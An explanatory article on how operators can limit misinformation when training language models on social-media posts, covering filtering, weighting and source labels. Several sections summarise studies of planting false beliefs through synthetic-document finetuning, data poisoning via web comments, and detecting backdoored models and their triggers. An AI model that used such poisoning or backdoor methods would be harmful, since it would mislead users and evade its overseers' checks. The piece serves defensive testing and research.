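Waiting does the most harm when people act on the answer the same day. In a hurricane, a model that learned the evacuation routes three days late would be useless. Corrections are also scarce. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reported that only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. With a high s and a low q0, the formula gives a delay of zero, but it only compares different delays. During a hurricane, it is better to keep the subject out of the update and have search read the emergency services'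 own pages than to train immediately on whatever people post.

A product recall causes a different problem, because the outdated answer was true when the model learned it. Until the next update, the model is still likely to repeat the old advice that a car seat or a medicine is safe. The recall notice comes from the manufacturer or a regulator, so waiting to see whether volunteers dispute it gains almost nothing. An operator can exempt such notices from the delay, but even with daily updates the model would retain the old advice for some hours, so it also needs to search for recalls before it answers.

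## Selecting, weighting and labelling sources

By the estimates above, most false claims remain in the collection after a delay, so the operator has to limit their effect by choosing which posts to train on and how much weight to give each one. Data pipelines usually begin by removing duplicates, which leaves less data to process in every later step.

### Copies and paraphrases

The simplest method computes a fingerprint of each post's text and keeps one post per fingerprint. It catches reposts and pasted text, but a single added exclamation mark changes the fingerprint. Near-duplicate matching is more tolerant. It breaks each post into overlapping fragments, such as every run of five characters, and compares the two sets:

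similarity = fragments found in both posts / fragments found in either post

Here are three posts compared in this way with "the town pool has closed for good":

| Post | Shared fragments | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| the town pool has closed for good!! | 29 of 31 | 0.94 |
| the town pool has not closed for good | 26 of 36 | 0.72 |
| they have shut our swimming pool permanently | 2 of 67 | 0.03 |

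With a threshold of 0.85, the software removes the post with the exclamation marks and keeps the paraphrase, which repeats the whole rumour. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would remove the denial and still keep the paraphrase. The problem is worse with longer posts, because adding one word changes the similarity less. Once a post is longer than about 65 characters, adding "not" leaves the similarity above 0.85, so the software treats the rumour and its denial as copies. If it keeps whichever came first, it will usually keep the rumour.

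Comparing every pair in a million posts would take about 500 billion comparisons. MinHash avoids most of them. It runs each post's fragments through a scrambling function and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two posts have the same smallest result equals their similarity, so repeating this with about a hundred functions gives each post a short list of numbers that can be used to estimate similarity well. The software then compares only posts whose lists partly match.

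Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, used MinHash to find near-duplicate Twitter posts. At a threshold of 0.85, 5.7% of short, very popular posts were near-copies, compared with 20.6% of long posts that nobody had liked or shared. A popular post can reach millions of people through reposts of a single text, so near-duplicate matching may remove more spam than viral content. The remaining versions of a viral claim are mostly in people's own words, which this method can't match.

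An operator could instead compare posts by meaning, using a model that converts each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. That should match "closed for good" with "shut permanently", but it may also match both with the council's denial, which is about the same pool. Limiting how many posts from each matched group enter the update is therefore safer than deleting all but one. A limit reduces how often the model trains on the claim, but it doesn't identify which version is true.

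### What ordinary filters let through

Filters remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. Graf and colleagues, who trained the models on slanted text described earlier, also measured how much text written by outsiders gets past these filters. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment under a web page ends up in a training collection. It multiplies three probabilities:

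P(included) = P(page carries comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives curation)

They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. In a simulation that changed no real website, they replaced existing comments with test text. Extraction, which strips menus and layout from a page, preserved 71.9% of it. Three filters followed, of which the general rules passed 28.8% of pages, the language filter 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality filter 47.1% of what was left. Together they passed 5.5%, so the estimate is

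0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of crawled pages could therefore carry such text into training, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open collection whose filters Graf and colleagues used. The two shares are not quite comparable, because the first is of pages before filtering and the second is of documents after it. The estimate also assumes that every page with comments contains the unwanted text, so it measures the opportunity for such text to enter training, not the amount of falsehood in any real collection.

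What the comments claimed had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages with their original comments survived curation 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with the test text. One page passed the quality filter with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filter scores the whole page for style and usefulness, and a false sentence in fluent English barely lowers that score. A filter that removed duplicates of whole documents made no difference, presumably because the same comment appears on a different page each time.

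Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite paragraphs in the style of Wikipedia, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting therefore removes noise but keeps most of the claims and gives them the tone of an encyclopedia. It also turns identical copies into paraphrases, so operators should remove duplicates before rewriting posts.

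HALFLIFE describes web pages, and a feed of posts offers less protection. Users write everything on a social platform, and the operator can collect it as plain text, so the first two probabilities are close to 1. If curation passed the same 5.5% of posts, the combined probability would be about 40 times as high as on the web. Web filters would probably reject many posts for being short, but an operator who wants to train on posts has to relax that rule.

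Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the page they appear on, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in, and comparing successive crawls of a page to find newly added text. Only using information about the source carries over easily to a platform, where a post has no surrounding page but has an author, a date and a history.

### Popular posts and reasoning

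The work of Xing and colleagues suggests that an operator should not treat likes and shares as a sign of good training text, even though they are the most obvious quality signal in platform data, because the platform has already counted them.

The researchers started from a million public Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 and built two training sets of about 1.2 million tokens each. One set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens that had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, and the other contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no such engagement. They continued pretraining four models on one set, the other, or a mixture of the two, then gave every model the same instruction tuning on 5,000 examples.

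Reasoning scores here come from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the models answered step by step. Long-text scores come from RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine details in a long passage. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Reasoning: original | After long, unpopular posts | After short, popular posts | Long text: original | After long, unpopular posts | After short, popular posts |
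|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

The fall from 72.1 to 57.2 quoted in the paper's abstract is by far the largest of the four. (An earlier version gave the starting score as 74.9.) The other models lost between 4 and 7 points. In about three quarters of its wrong answers, Llama 3 8B answered without working through the question.

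Length and popularity both contributed. When Xing and colleagues selected posts only by length, Llama's reasoning score was 10 points lower after training on short posts than on long ones. When they selected only by popularity, the gap was 16.6 points. Length mattered more for long texts. The size of the popularity effect is odd because the model never sees like counts. The researchers found more anger and negative sentiment in the short, popular set, but they present these differences only as possible explanations.

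Two further comparisons weaken the result. After training on the same amount of ordinary web text, Llama's reasoning score was 66.6, so more than a third of the gap between the two sets of posts comes from how well the model did after training on the long, unpopular ones. After a random sample of tweets, its reasoning score was 66.8, about the same as after web text, but its long-text score was 76.4 rather than 90.3. Fewer than 3% of the posts in the collection were popular enough for the viral set, so popularity can hardly explain the damage from random tweets, and their shortness is a likelier cause.

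Mixing in long, unpopular posts also reduced the damage from short, popular ones. When short, popular posts made up 20% of the mix, Llama scored 71.2 on reasoning, less than a point below its score with none. At 50%, it scored 69.3. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented most of the damage, but the model then learned much less from the posts.

None of these results measure whether a model has learned falsehoods. A model may skip its reasoning and still answer correctly that the pool is open, or learn the rumour and reason well from it. Xing and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of misinformation. In a second experiment, they used GPT-4o-mini to label posts as junk based on their content, including conspiracy theories and misleading claims. Training only on that junk lowered Llama's reasoning score from 76.6 to 67.7, but mixing in 20% better posts removed the loss. Sensational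 content therefore did less harm to ability than short, popular content, though it might do more harm to factual accuracy.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Most of the detailed tests used one model, and a real update would mix posts with far more text of other kinds. Still, the results are a reason not to give popular posts extra weight, and so is the finding by Vosoughi and colleagues that false claims attract more retweets than true ones. Further training only partly repaired the damage, as a later section describes.

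### Giving some posts less weight

Filtering either keeps a post or discards it. Weighting lets the operator keep a doubtful post but reduce its influence. If ℓᵢ is the ordinary next-word loss on post i, and a batch is the group of N posts that the model processes in one training step, the weighted loss is

L = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ

A weight of 1 leaves a post's influence unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes the post. *From Reliable Text to Real Voices* (2026) uses this loss to train a speech synthesizer on recordings of uneven quality. It measures the disagreement d for each example and sets

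w = max(0.10, (1 − min(d, 1))³)

An example with a disagreement (d) of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.51, and one with 0.6 gets the minimum of 0.10. For posts, d would have to measure how unreliable the source is, which is much harder to establish than whether a recording fits its text.

The effect on the pool rumour follows from the arithmetic of repetition. When posts have different weights, the best prediction is no longer the share of posts that contain "closed" but the share of the total weight:

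p = weight of posts saying "closed" / weight of all posts on the subject

Suppose nine anonymous accounts repeat the rumour and the council denies it once. With equal weights, p is 90%. If the anonymous posts get a weight of 0.1 each, they add up to 0.9 against the council's 1, and p falls to 47%. But with 900 anonymous posts, the same weights put p at about 99%. Weighting therefore works only after the operator has removed copies or limited the number of posts per claim.

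*From Reliable Text to Real Voices* also points out that smaller weights don't shrink the model's training steps in proportion. AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, scales each correction relative to the size of recent ones. If every post in an update has a weight of 0.1, the model may learn nearly as much as if every weight were 1. An operator who distrusts a whole platform must therefore mix its posts with better text for the weights to have much effect.

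A model can also weight sources when it answers from search results. *CrEst* (2025) estimates the credibility of each retrieved document and reduces the model's attention to doubtful ones. An operator can correct a mistaken score immediately, but a mistaken training weight affects the model until it is next retrained.

### Telling the model where a text came from

Another approach keeps each post at full weight but puts a label naming its source before the text. The model then learns to predict each token from the source as well as the earlier text. In principle, it can learn that anonymous accounts write "the pool is closed" while the council writes "the pool is open", without averaging the two. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this kind of labelling, as did Gao and colleagues later in their 2025 work on "metadata conditioning".

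If a user asks a question with no source attached and the model treats it as coming from a typical mix of sources, the model's probability of answering "closed" is again close to the overall share. The operator can put a trusted source's label in the prompt, or hope that the model has learned to rely on some sources more than others.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models learn which sources to rely on. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them, such as what "xyz" did for a living. The training text also included definitions linking each alias to a person. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that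 did not.

The researchers then trained the model on correct definitions of new aliases, half with each tag, without any questions to check them against. Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, so what it had learned about a source affected how much it used that source's later statements. It had predicted both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference would not have shown up in the training loss.

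The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it grew with the size of the model. It weakened when the tags were a less reliable guide to the definitions' accuracy, as they would be for real accounts, since few are always right or always wrong. The model also absorbed some of the false definitions in the first stage, even though they made its answers slightly worse. In one test, it used definitions with a tag it had not seen before better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. So a source label may reduce how much a model learns from an unreliable account, but it doesn't stop the learning entirely.

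Models may already have learned to treat some well-known outlets as more credible than others. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) examined models that process images as well as text. In one of them, it found a component that responded to *The New York Times*, Reuters and the BBC, and another that responded to the *Enquirer*, the *Sun* and the *Mirror*. It also combined strong and weak brands with well-sourced and poorly sourced versions of the same facts. The models judged a poorly sourced story from a strong brand credible and a well-sourced story from a weak brand not credible. Overall, the brand affected their judgments about 1.8 times as much as the content did. When asked only about the quality of the sourcing, the models followed the content and ignored the brand.

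If language models do the same with text, they could treat a false post that opens with "BBC reports" as if it came from the BBC. The operator should therefore label each post using the platform's record of who posted it, rather than let the model infer the source from the wording.

### Who decides which sources are credible?

Weights and labels both require someone to rank sources, and a company that ranks them for a widely used model gains influence over what many people read. It could favour governments it depends on, or its owner's friends. Even a ranking made in good faith tends to favour established institutions, which are sometimes wrong when an unknown user is right. A high weight for *The Telegraph* would have given its false story about a Chinese cargo plane more influence than any anonymous correction.

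Leaving sources unranked still favors some of them. If every post has equal weight, whoever posts most has the most influence, which helps spammers and organized campaigns. *Brand-as-Memory* also suggests that a model trained without explicit weights may still learn its own ranking of sources, which nobody chose openly and outsiders can't easily inspect.

An operator can make the judgement less personal by scoring accounts on their record. Suppose that fact-checks or Community Notes have assessed n of an account's claims and found t of them true. A simple score is

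(t + 1) / (n + 2)

An account with 18 true claims out of 18 checked scores 0.95, and one with 2 out of 8 scores 0.30. An account that nobody has checked scores 0.50, and because corrections are scarce, almost every account would get that score. The record is also skewed, since fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect. Accounts in languages with few note writers would have less of a record, however accurate they were.

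Community Notes require agreement between raters with opposing views, which makes it harder for one political side to control the result but leaves many disputed posts without a verdict.

A narrow ranking of sources is easier to defend than a general one. A water company is a good source on whether the tap water is safe to drink today, but a poor one on whether its prices are fair. An operator could give official notices extra weight only for matters such as recalls and closures, and publish the list. The operator would still have to decide who is credible, but outsiders could see each decision and dispute it.

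### Posts already marked false

When a post has a displayed note or a fact-check, the operator can drop the post or keep it with the correction attached. Keeping both may teach the model the rumour, even though training on a rumour and its refutation should prepare the model to answer people who ask about it.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well warnings protect a model. They used synthetic document finetuning, the method of planting false beliefs described earlier, to train a model of 70 billion weights on 40,000 invented documents per falsehood. In some versions, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer warning also pointed out which parts were untrue.

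The warnings weakened belief only in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on plausible ones, including invented news events. More conspicuous warnings, including one that gave the document's origin as "Makebelievistan", were no more effective. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it readily identified them as false.

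A likely reason is that next-word training raises the probability of each of the hundreds of tokens that assert the claim after the warning. The model could learn to predict the claim only after a warning, but nothing forces it to, and a plausible claim fits easily with the rest of what it has learned.

Only one variant tested by Slocum and colleagues prevented false belief across every type of fact. They wrote the training text as conversations, each beginning with an instruction that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the model no longer asserted them. The researchers think the model had learned to play a role and that its ordinary answers had not changed. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a plain document.

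These documents differ from posts with notes in ways that could matter. A fact-check or a note can be as long as the post it corrects, and it usually gives the true version as well as a warning. The model also trained on tens of thousands of documents about each falsehood, far more than most rumours would contribute once copies were removed. Even so, the results are strong enough that an operator shouldn't rely on the word "false" at the top of a post.

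If an operator does keep both texts, their order matters. When the note comes after the post, as it does on X, the model learns to predict the claim before it has seen any correction. Putting the note first at least makes the warning available. A more thorough solution is to leave the post's tokens out of the loss:

L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 for tokens in the false post and 1 for tokens in the note. The model reads the rumour as context but is trained only to predict the correction. Slocum and colleagues used this kind of masking for a short tag at the top of their documents, but not for the false text, so the idea that it would help here is an inference.

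The simplest choice is to drop the post and keep the correction, rewritten to make sense on its own: "The town pool is open. The council denied reports that it had closed." The correction has to cover the whole misleading story. In the bushfire study by Tian and Rizoiu, putting the right number in the passages did not stop models from learning the arrest story. Many notes correct a figure or a date, and a pipeline that only pasted the right figure into the old post would still teach the model the rest of the falsehood.

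### Chatbot replies that return to the feed

Grok posts its answers on X, where they become platform data. An operator who trains on the feed without removing them will train a new model partly on an earlier model's mistakes. The extremist replies of July 2025 are an extreme case, but an ordinary wrong answer about a swimming pool could enter the training data in the same way and is much harder to notice.

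A small calculation gives an idea of the effect. Let h be the share of people's posts on a subject that assert the rumour, a the share of the chatbot's replies that do, and c the chatbot's share of all posts on the subject. The share in the next update is

(1 − c) · h + c · a

As an invented example, suppose that 60% of people's posts on the subject assert the rumour and the chatbot writes a fifth of all posts on it. If the chatbot repeats the rumour in 60% of its replies, the share of all posts asserting it stays at 60%. But chatbots tend to give their most probable answer, and if this one repeats the rumour every time, the share rises to 68%. The replies can also keep a rumour in the training data after people stop posting it. If nobody else asserts the rumour but the chatbot still repeats it in 60% of its replies, 12% of the posts on the subject in the next update will assert it.

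Xing and colleagues cite earlier research on a broader problem with generated text called model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose rare knowledge.

Removing the chatbot's own replies is easy, because the operator knows which account posted them. Users also paste those replies into their own posts, and the operator can find many of these copies by near-duplicate matching against a log of past answers. This matching will miss posts that reword an answer, just as it misses paraphrased rumours. Text from other companies' chatbots is even harder to remove, since the operator doesn't have their logs and the people who post it may not say where it came from.

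A rule against all AI-written text would also remove some useful material. For example, it would exclude AI-written Community Notes that human raters have approved, a check that ordinary chatbot replies have not passed.

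## Testing an updated model for false beliefs

Some false posts will get past any delay, filter or source label, so an operator needs to find out what an updated model has learned before releasing it. Asking the model about a list of false claims is a reasonable start, but it can miss falsehoods that affect the model's other work. It can also lead the operator to blame the posts for errors that any further training would have caused.

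### A test to run before each release

The operator first collects true and false claims that circulated during the period the update covers. Without the true claims, a model that denied every surprising report would get a perfect score.

Fact-checks are the easiest place to find false claims for the test, but an operator who has already used them to remove posts would mostly be testing the filter. More than half of the election rumours that Wack and colleagues followed never received a fact-check. Some of the test claims should therefore come from a random sample of claims in the feed that people check by hand.

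The operator needs to test each claim with several kinds of question. For the swimming pool, these are a direct question about whether the pool is open, an open request that doesn't mention the pool, for a short guide to summer activities in the town, and a dependent task, which is to plan a Saturday for a family that wants to swim. The operator puts all of these to the old model, the updated model and a matched control, with search off and no system prompt.

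People should then label the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Tian and Rizoiu sorted answers into true answers, planted falsehoods, answers that asserted both, refusals, other answers and unusable text. Two people agreed on 656 of 660 answers about capital cities. They agreed much less on vaguer judgments, such as whether an answer about the bushfires responded to the question (126 of 240), so labels should be narrow.

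Unusable replies need their own label because training on falsehoods can also make a model stop following the requested answer format. When Churina and colleagues asked an altered model about the hockey puck, it answered "ball" to a plain question but often failed to follow instructions to reply with yes or no. Scoring only for the false answer would count those replies as harmless.

### Guess the Capital

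Tian and Rizoiu built a game, Guess the Capital, to test whether a model's direct answer about a fact predicts its decisions when they depend on that fact. They trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 false sentences per targeted country. For each model, they also trained a control on the same number of sentences giving the true capital. None of the training text mentioned the game.

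The board has eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program has to pick the capital, and its only clues are the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the capital is one of four named cities. The model answers from memory without seeing the board. Every card appears in a different combination of questions, so each would produce its own pattern of answers if it were the capital. These are the patterns for three cards on a possible board:

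| If the capital were | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ottawa | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong answer can't change the result. If the model follows the Paris pattern but answers yes to question 2, six of its answers match Paris and four match Berlin. The program picks Berlin over Paris only if the model's answers match Berlin on at least three of the four questions where the two patterns differ, or on two if a tie-break favours Berlin. The program's rule is fixed, so training on falsehoods can change the pick only by changing the model's answers.

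The table gives the results as percentages. The direct test uses prompts such as an unfinished sentence that stops just before the capital's name, and compares the probabilities of the true and false capitals coming next.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False card picked: control | False card picked: false training | True card picked: control | True card picked: false training |
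|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

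Models that preferred the false capital in almost every direct test led the program to it in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games. The program's tolerance for errors explains some, but not most, of this gap. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 100% in its direct test and about 28% for models trained on the truth. It seems that much of what the model learned was how to complete a sentence about a capital, and that this carried over only partly to a question about a group of cities.

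Direct tests can exaggerate the danger, but they also miss some of the damage if they count only the planted answer. Gemma-2-9B led the program to the true card 26.4 points less often than its control did, but only 10.3 of those points went to the false capital. The rest went to cities that the false sentences had not named as that country's capital. On the board above, for example, a model that answered yes to every question except question 4 would match Paris, Berlin and Ottawa equally well, and the tie-break could select Ottawa.

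False training can change a model's decisions involving a fact even when the model still passes the direct test on that fact. With 500 false sentences per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. False training changed a correct pick to the false capital on 63 boards in the 0.5-billion-weight model, and 26 of those boards came from these 15 cases. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, 12 of 18 did. Two truthfully trained models that differed only in their random settings produced an average of 3 such changes at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger. The 15 cases passed the direct test because the true capital was still ahead, but its lead had almost disappeared.

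Asking a model for intermediate steps can also bring out a falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu asked one altered model for the currency used in Chile's capital, it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When they asked it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave the euro as the currency. Across 231 such questions to three altered models, answers followed the false capital 63 times when the model had to name the city first and once when it did not. Operators should therefore include tasks with written steps in their tests, since many people use chatbots that way.

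The training data contained extreme proportions of false sentences, about 35% of tokens for the two smallest models, so the rates don't predict the effect of training on a month of posts.

### What the matched control shows

Comparing an updated model with the old one shows what changed but not why. Tian and Rizoiu measured the difference on MMLU, a general benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on text that gave either Madrid or Beijing as the capital of Spain and, separately, on text that put the spleen on either the correct or the wrong side of the body.

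| Subject of the training text | MMLU score before | After true text | After false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.4% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| Position of the spleen | 77.4% | 69.6% | 69.3% |

More than 90% of the loss also appeared after training on truthful data, so someone who compared the old model only with the one trained on falsehoods would have blamed misinformation for what was mostly ordinary forgetting.

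MMLU could not have revealed the model's false belief about where the spleen is. Only six of its questions mention the spleen, and only two ask about its position. The model trained on the falsehood answered both correctly, although it preferred the false version on all 12 of the researchers' own questions about the spleen's position. A steady benchmark score therefore doesn't show that an update is free of falsehoods.

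One control may not be enough. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital experiment with different random settings, the model trained on false capitals, such as Beijing for Spain, scored 0.3 points below its control in two runs and 10.4 points above it in the third. The third result reflected an unusually low control score of 61.1%, not an improvement from the false training. Several pairs of runs would show how much the scores vary by chance.

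A control for a real update is hard to build because an operator who knew which posts were false would have removed them. One solution is to group the posts by claim, randomly split the groups into two halves, and train two copies of the model, leaving a different half out of each. Each claim is then missing from one copy's training data, so that copy serves as the control for that claim, and the operator doesn't need to know which claims are false. This doubles the cost of training, so an operator might do it only for occasional updates, to learn how readily the process absorbs different kinds of claims.

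### How many claims to test

Suppose that an operator tests 200 false claims. The old model asserts 4 of them and the updated model asserts 14, an increase from 2% to 7%. (These and the other figures in this example are invented.) If the answers came from two independent samples, the standard error of the 5-point gain would be

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 200) ≈ 0.021

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1 to 9 points. The update has probably done some harm, but the amount is very uncertain.

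The samples are not independent, however, because both models answered questions about the same claims. A paired test uses this by looking only at the claims on which the models differ. If the updated model alone asserts b of the n claims and the old model alone asserts c, then

gain = (b − c) / n
standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If the updated model still asserts the original four claims and has added ten, b is 10 and c is 0, and the interval narrows to about 2 to 8 points. If updates only shuffled answers at random, ten changes would all go the same way about once in 500 tests. If the model instead dropped three of the original four and added 13, the gain would be the same, but the interval would again be about 1 to 9 points. The paired test is better because it distinguishes these cases, and it also gives the operator a list of changed claims to investigate.

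The control can change the conclusion. Suppose the control asserts 9 of the claims, including 2 that the updated model does not, and the updated model asserts 7 that the control does not. The estimated gain from the false posts is then 2.5 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 5.4. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 2 would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the operator could not confidently attribute the gain to the posts.

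A panel of 10 claims, the number in each NewsGuard audit, can detect only a very large effect. If an update caused the model to assert 5% of the false claims in circulation, a random panel of 10 would include none of them 60% of the time. Even if the model asserted none of the 10, it could still assert as many as about 26% of those in circulation. A paired test comparing answers before and after the update would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only if at least six answers changed from true to false and none changed from false to true.

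Testing only ten claims can be worthwhile if they are the ten most likely to hurt someone, because the operator then wants to know whether the model believes those claims, not its overall rate of false beliefs. Asking about each claim in 20 wordings measures each belief better, but it is less informative about the overall rate than testing 200 different claims. Similarly, 200 claims from five big news stories reveal less about an update than 200 unrelated claims, because a model's answers about the same story tend to be related.

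### How deep a belief goes

A model may repeat a claim without using it elsewhere, or drop it at the first objection. Slocum and colleagues devised tests for both behaviors. One of their planted falsehoods was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, where the temperature matters. They asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, which follow from the baking temperature, without mentioning the temperature itself. They also asked for rough estimates that depend on how hot the ovens run, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment.

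They then challenged the model in three ways. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false claim was true, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

Beliefs planted by training on thousands of synthetic documents generally survived these challenges unless they were absurd. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. When the falsehood appeared only in the system prompt, the model used it in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. A single test could also give a misleading result. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a passage about it.

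An operator could reserve these slower tests for claims that the updated model asserts and the control does not. The operator should also challenge the model on true claims in the same way, because if it gives those up too, giving up the rumour is not evidence that it doubts the rumour in particular.

Invented events from after a model's cutoff, which most resemble fresh rumours, caused two problems. The original model often agreed with them because they were plausible. It also declined to answer about half of the direct questions, compared with a fifth after training. A model can therefore assert more falsehoods just because it declines less often. The operator should report refusals separately and calculate the share of false answers out of all questions, not just those answered.

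Examining a model's internal state does not reliably reveal false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations to separate true statements from planted false ones. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed every invented event from after the cutoff, and three of the five sets of false claims about earlier events.

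### Misleading results

Searching automatically for the false answer takes little effort but is unreliable. In the bushfire study, some answers no longer contained the number 183 but still repeated the arson story. Tian and Rizoiu also tested decisions based on the number of people charged, by checking whether each reported number was above 50 or above 100. The true figure was 24. As the misled models stopped answering 183, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because most of the replacement figures were also too high.

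Small changes in wording and scoring can also reverse a result. Tian and Rizoiu asked a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on falsehoods to name 12 capitals. It gave the false capital in 1 answer when they counted only bare city names, and in 6 when they also counted full sentences. When they asked for a sentence, it gave the false capital in 11 answers. In 10 of the 17 false answers across the two prompts, the model's probabilities had favoured the true capital, so an operator has to read what the model writes as well as compare probabilities.

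A leading prompt such as "Why did the town pool close for good?" may produce a false explanation even from a model that has never trained on the rumour. Comparison with the control removes some of this effect, but if both models accept the premise every time, the question can't show any difference between them. Neutral and leading prompts therefore need separate scores.

If search stays on, the test doesn't measure the weights alone. The operator should check the logs to confirm that search was off, because the app's search setting may not apply to the interface the test uses.

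Some claims have no settled answer on the day of the test, and the answers to others change. For example, a swimming pool may be open when the operator compiles the list of claims but closed by the release date. The list should therefore give a date and a source for each answer. Disputed claims belong in a separate group that does not count towards the score. Once the facts are clear, the operator can test saved copies of the models on that group again.

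### Falsehoods that are not on the list

A list can't cover rumours that nobody noticed. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, looked for new content without knowing its subject. They started a text with an almost empty prompt, such as "The", and chose each following token by a score that exaggerates the difference between the new and old models:

score = (1 + β) · log p_new − β · log p_old

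With β = 1, a word that rose from 1% to 4% scores higher than one that stayed at 10%. Across 50 short texts per model, this method recovered specific planted details in 16 of 20 cases. It also revealed an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared repeatedly in the model-written training documents.

Each of those models was trained on documents about one false subject. With a model trained on a month of posts, the same method would bring up true news, slang and advertising along with any rumours, and people would still have to check what it found. Brzozowski and colleagues leave naturally occurring text to future work.

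Other detection methods look for deliberate tampering. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models trained to insert certain words or sentences when doing one kind of task, such as writing verse. Their method, *Localize-and-Detect*, finds the tasks on which the new and old models differ most, then looks for words that recur only in the new model's responses. It identified the right task for 56 of 108 altered models, including 45 of the 53 in which the tampering had worked well, and flagged 1 of 30 clean models. When the researchers supplied the right task and removed the comparison with the old model, detection rose to 107 of 108, but the method also raised false alarms in 96 of 430 tests on clean models. A news update adds many new names and phrases, so the method would probably flag more than 1 in 30 clean models updated on news.

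Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 models with backdoors, most of which produce unwanted behaviour only when a trigger appears in the prompt. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, where the trigger had appeared in prompts during training. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 model-attack combinations and in the top three in 17. These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a real tester would not know where to put the trigger or be sure that it was among the candidates. Many harmless tokens also set off the behaviour, and in one model 97% of the random tokens did. In an accompanying post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, the researchers report that a method based on how triggers affect the weights recovered 42% of the triggers, while two other methods recovered none.

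They argue in the post that a tester can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. A viral falsehood is easier to find in one way, because it needs no trigger and can appear in answers to ordinary questions about its subject. But a search for triggers would not reveal it. The most useful result for an operator may be that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points relative to clean controls, while scores on other benchmarks barely changed. TruthfulQA scores rose after some attacks and fell after others, so an unexpected improvement is also worth investigating.

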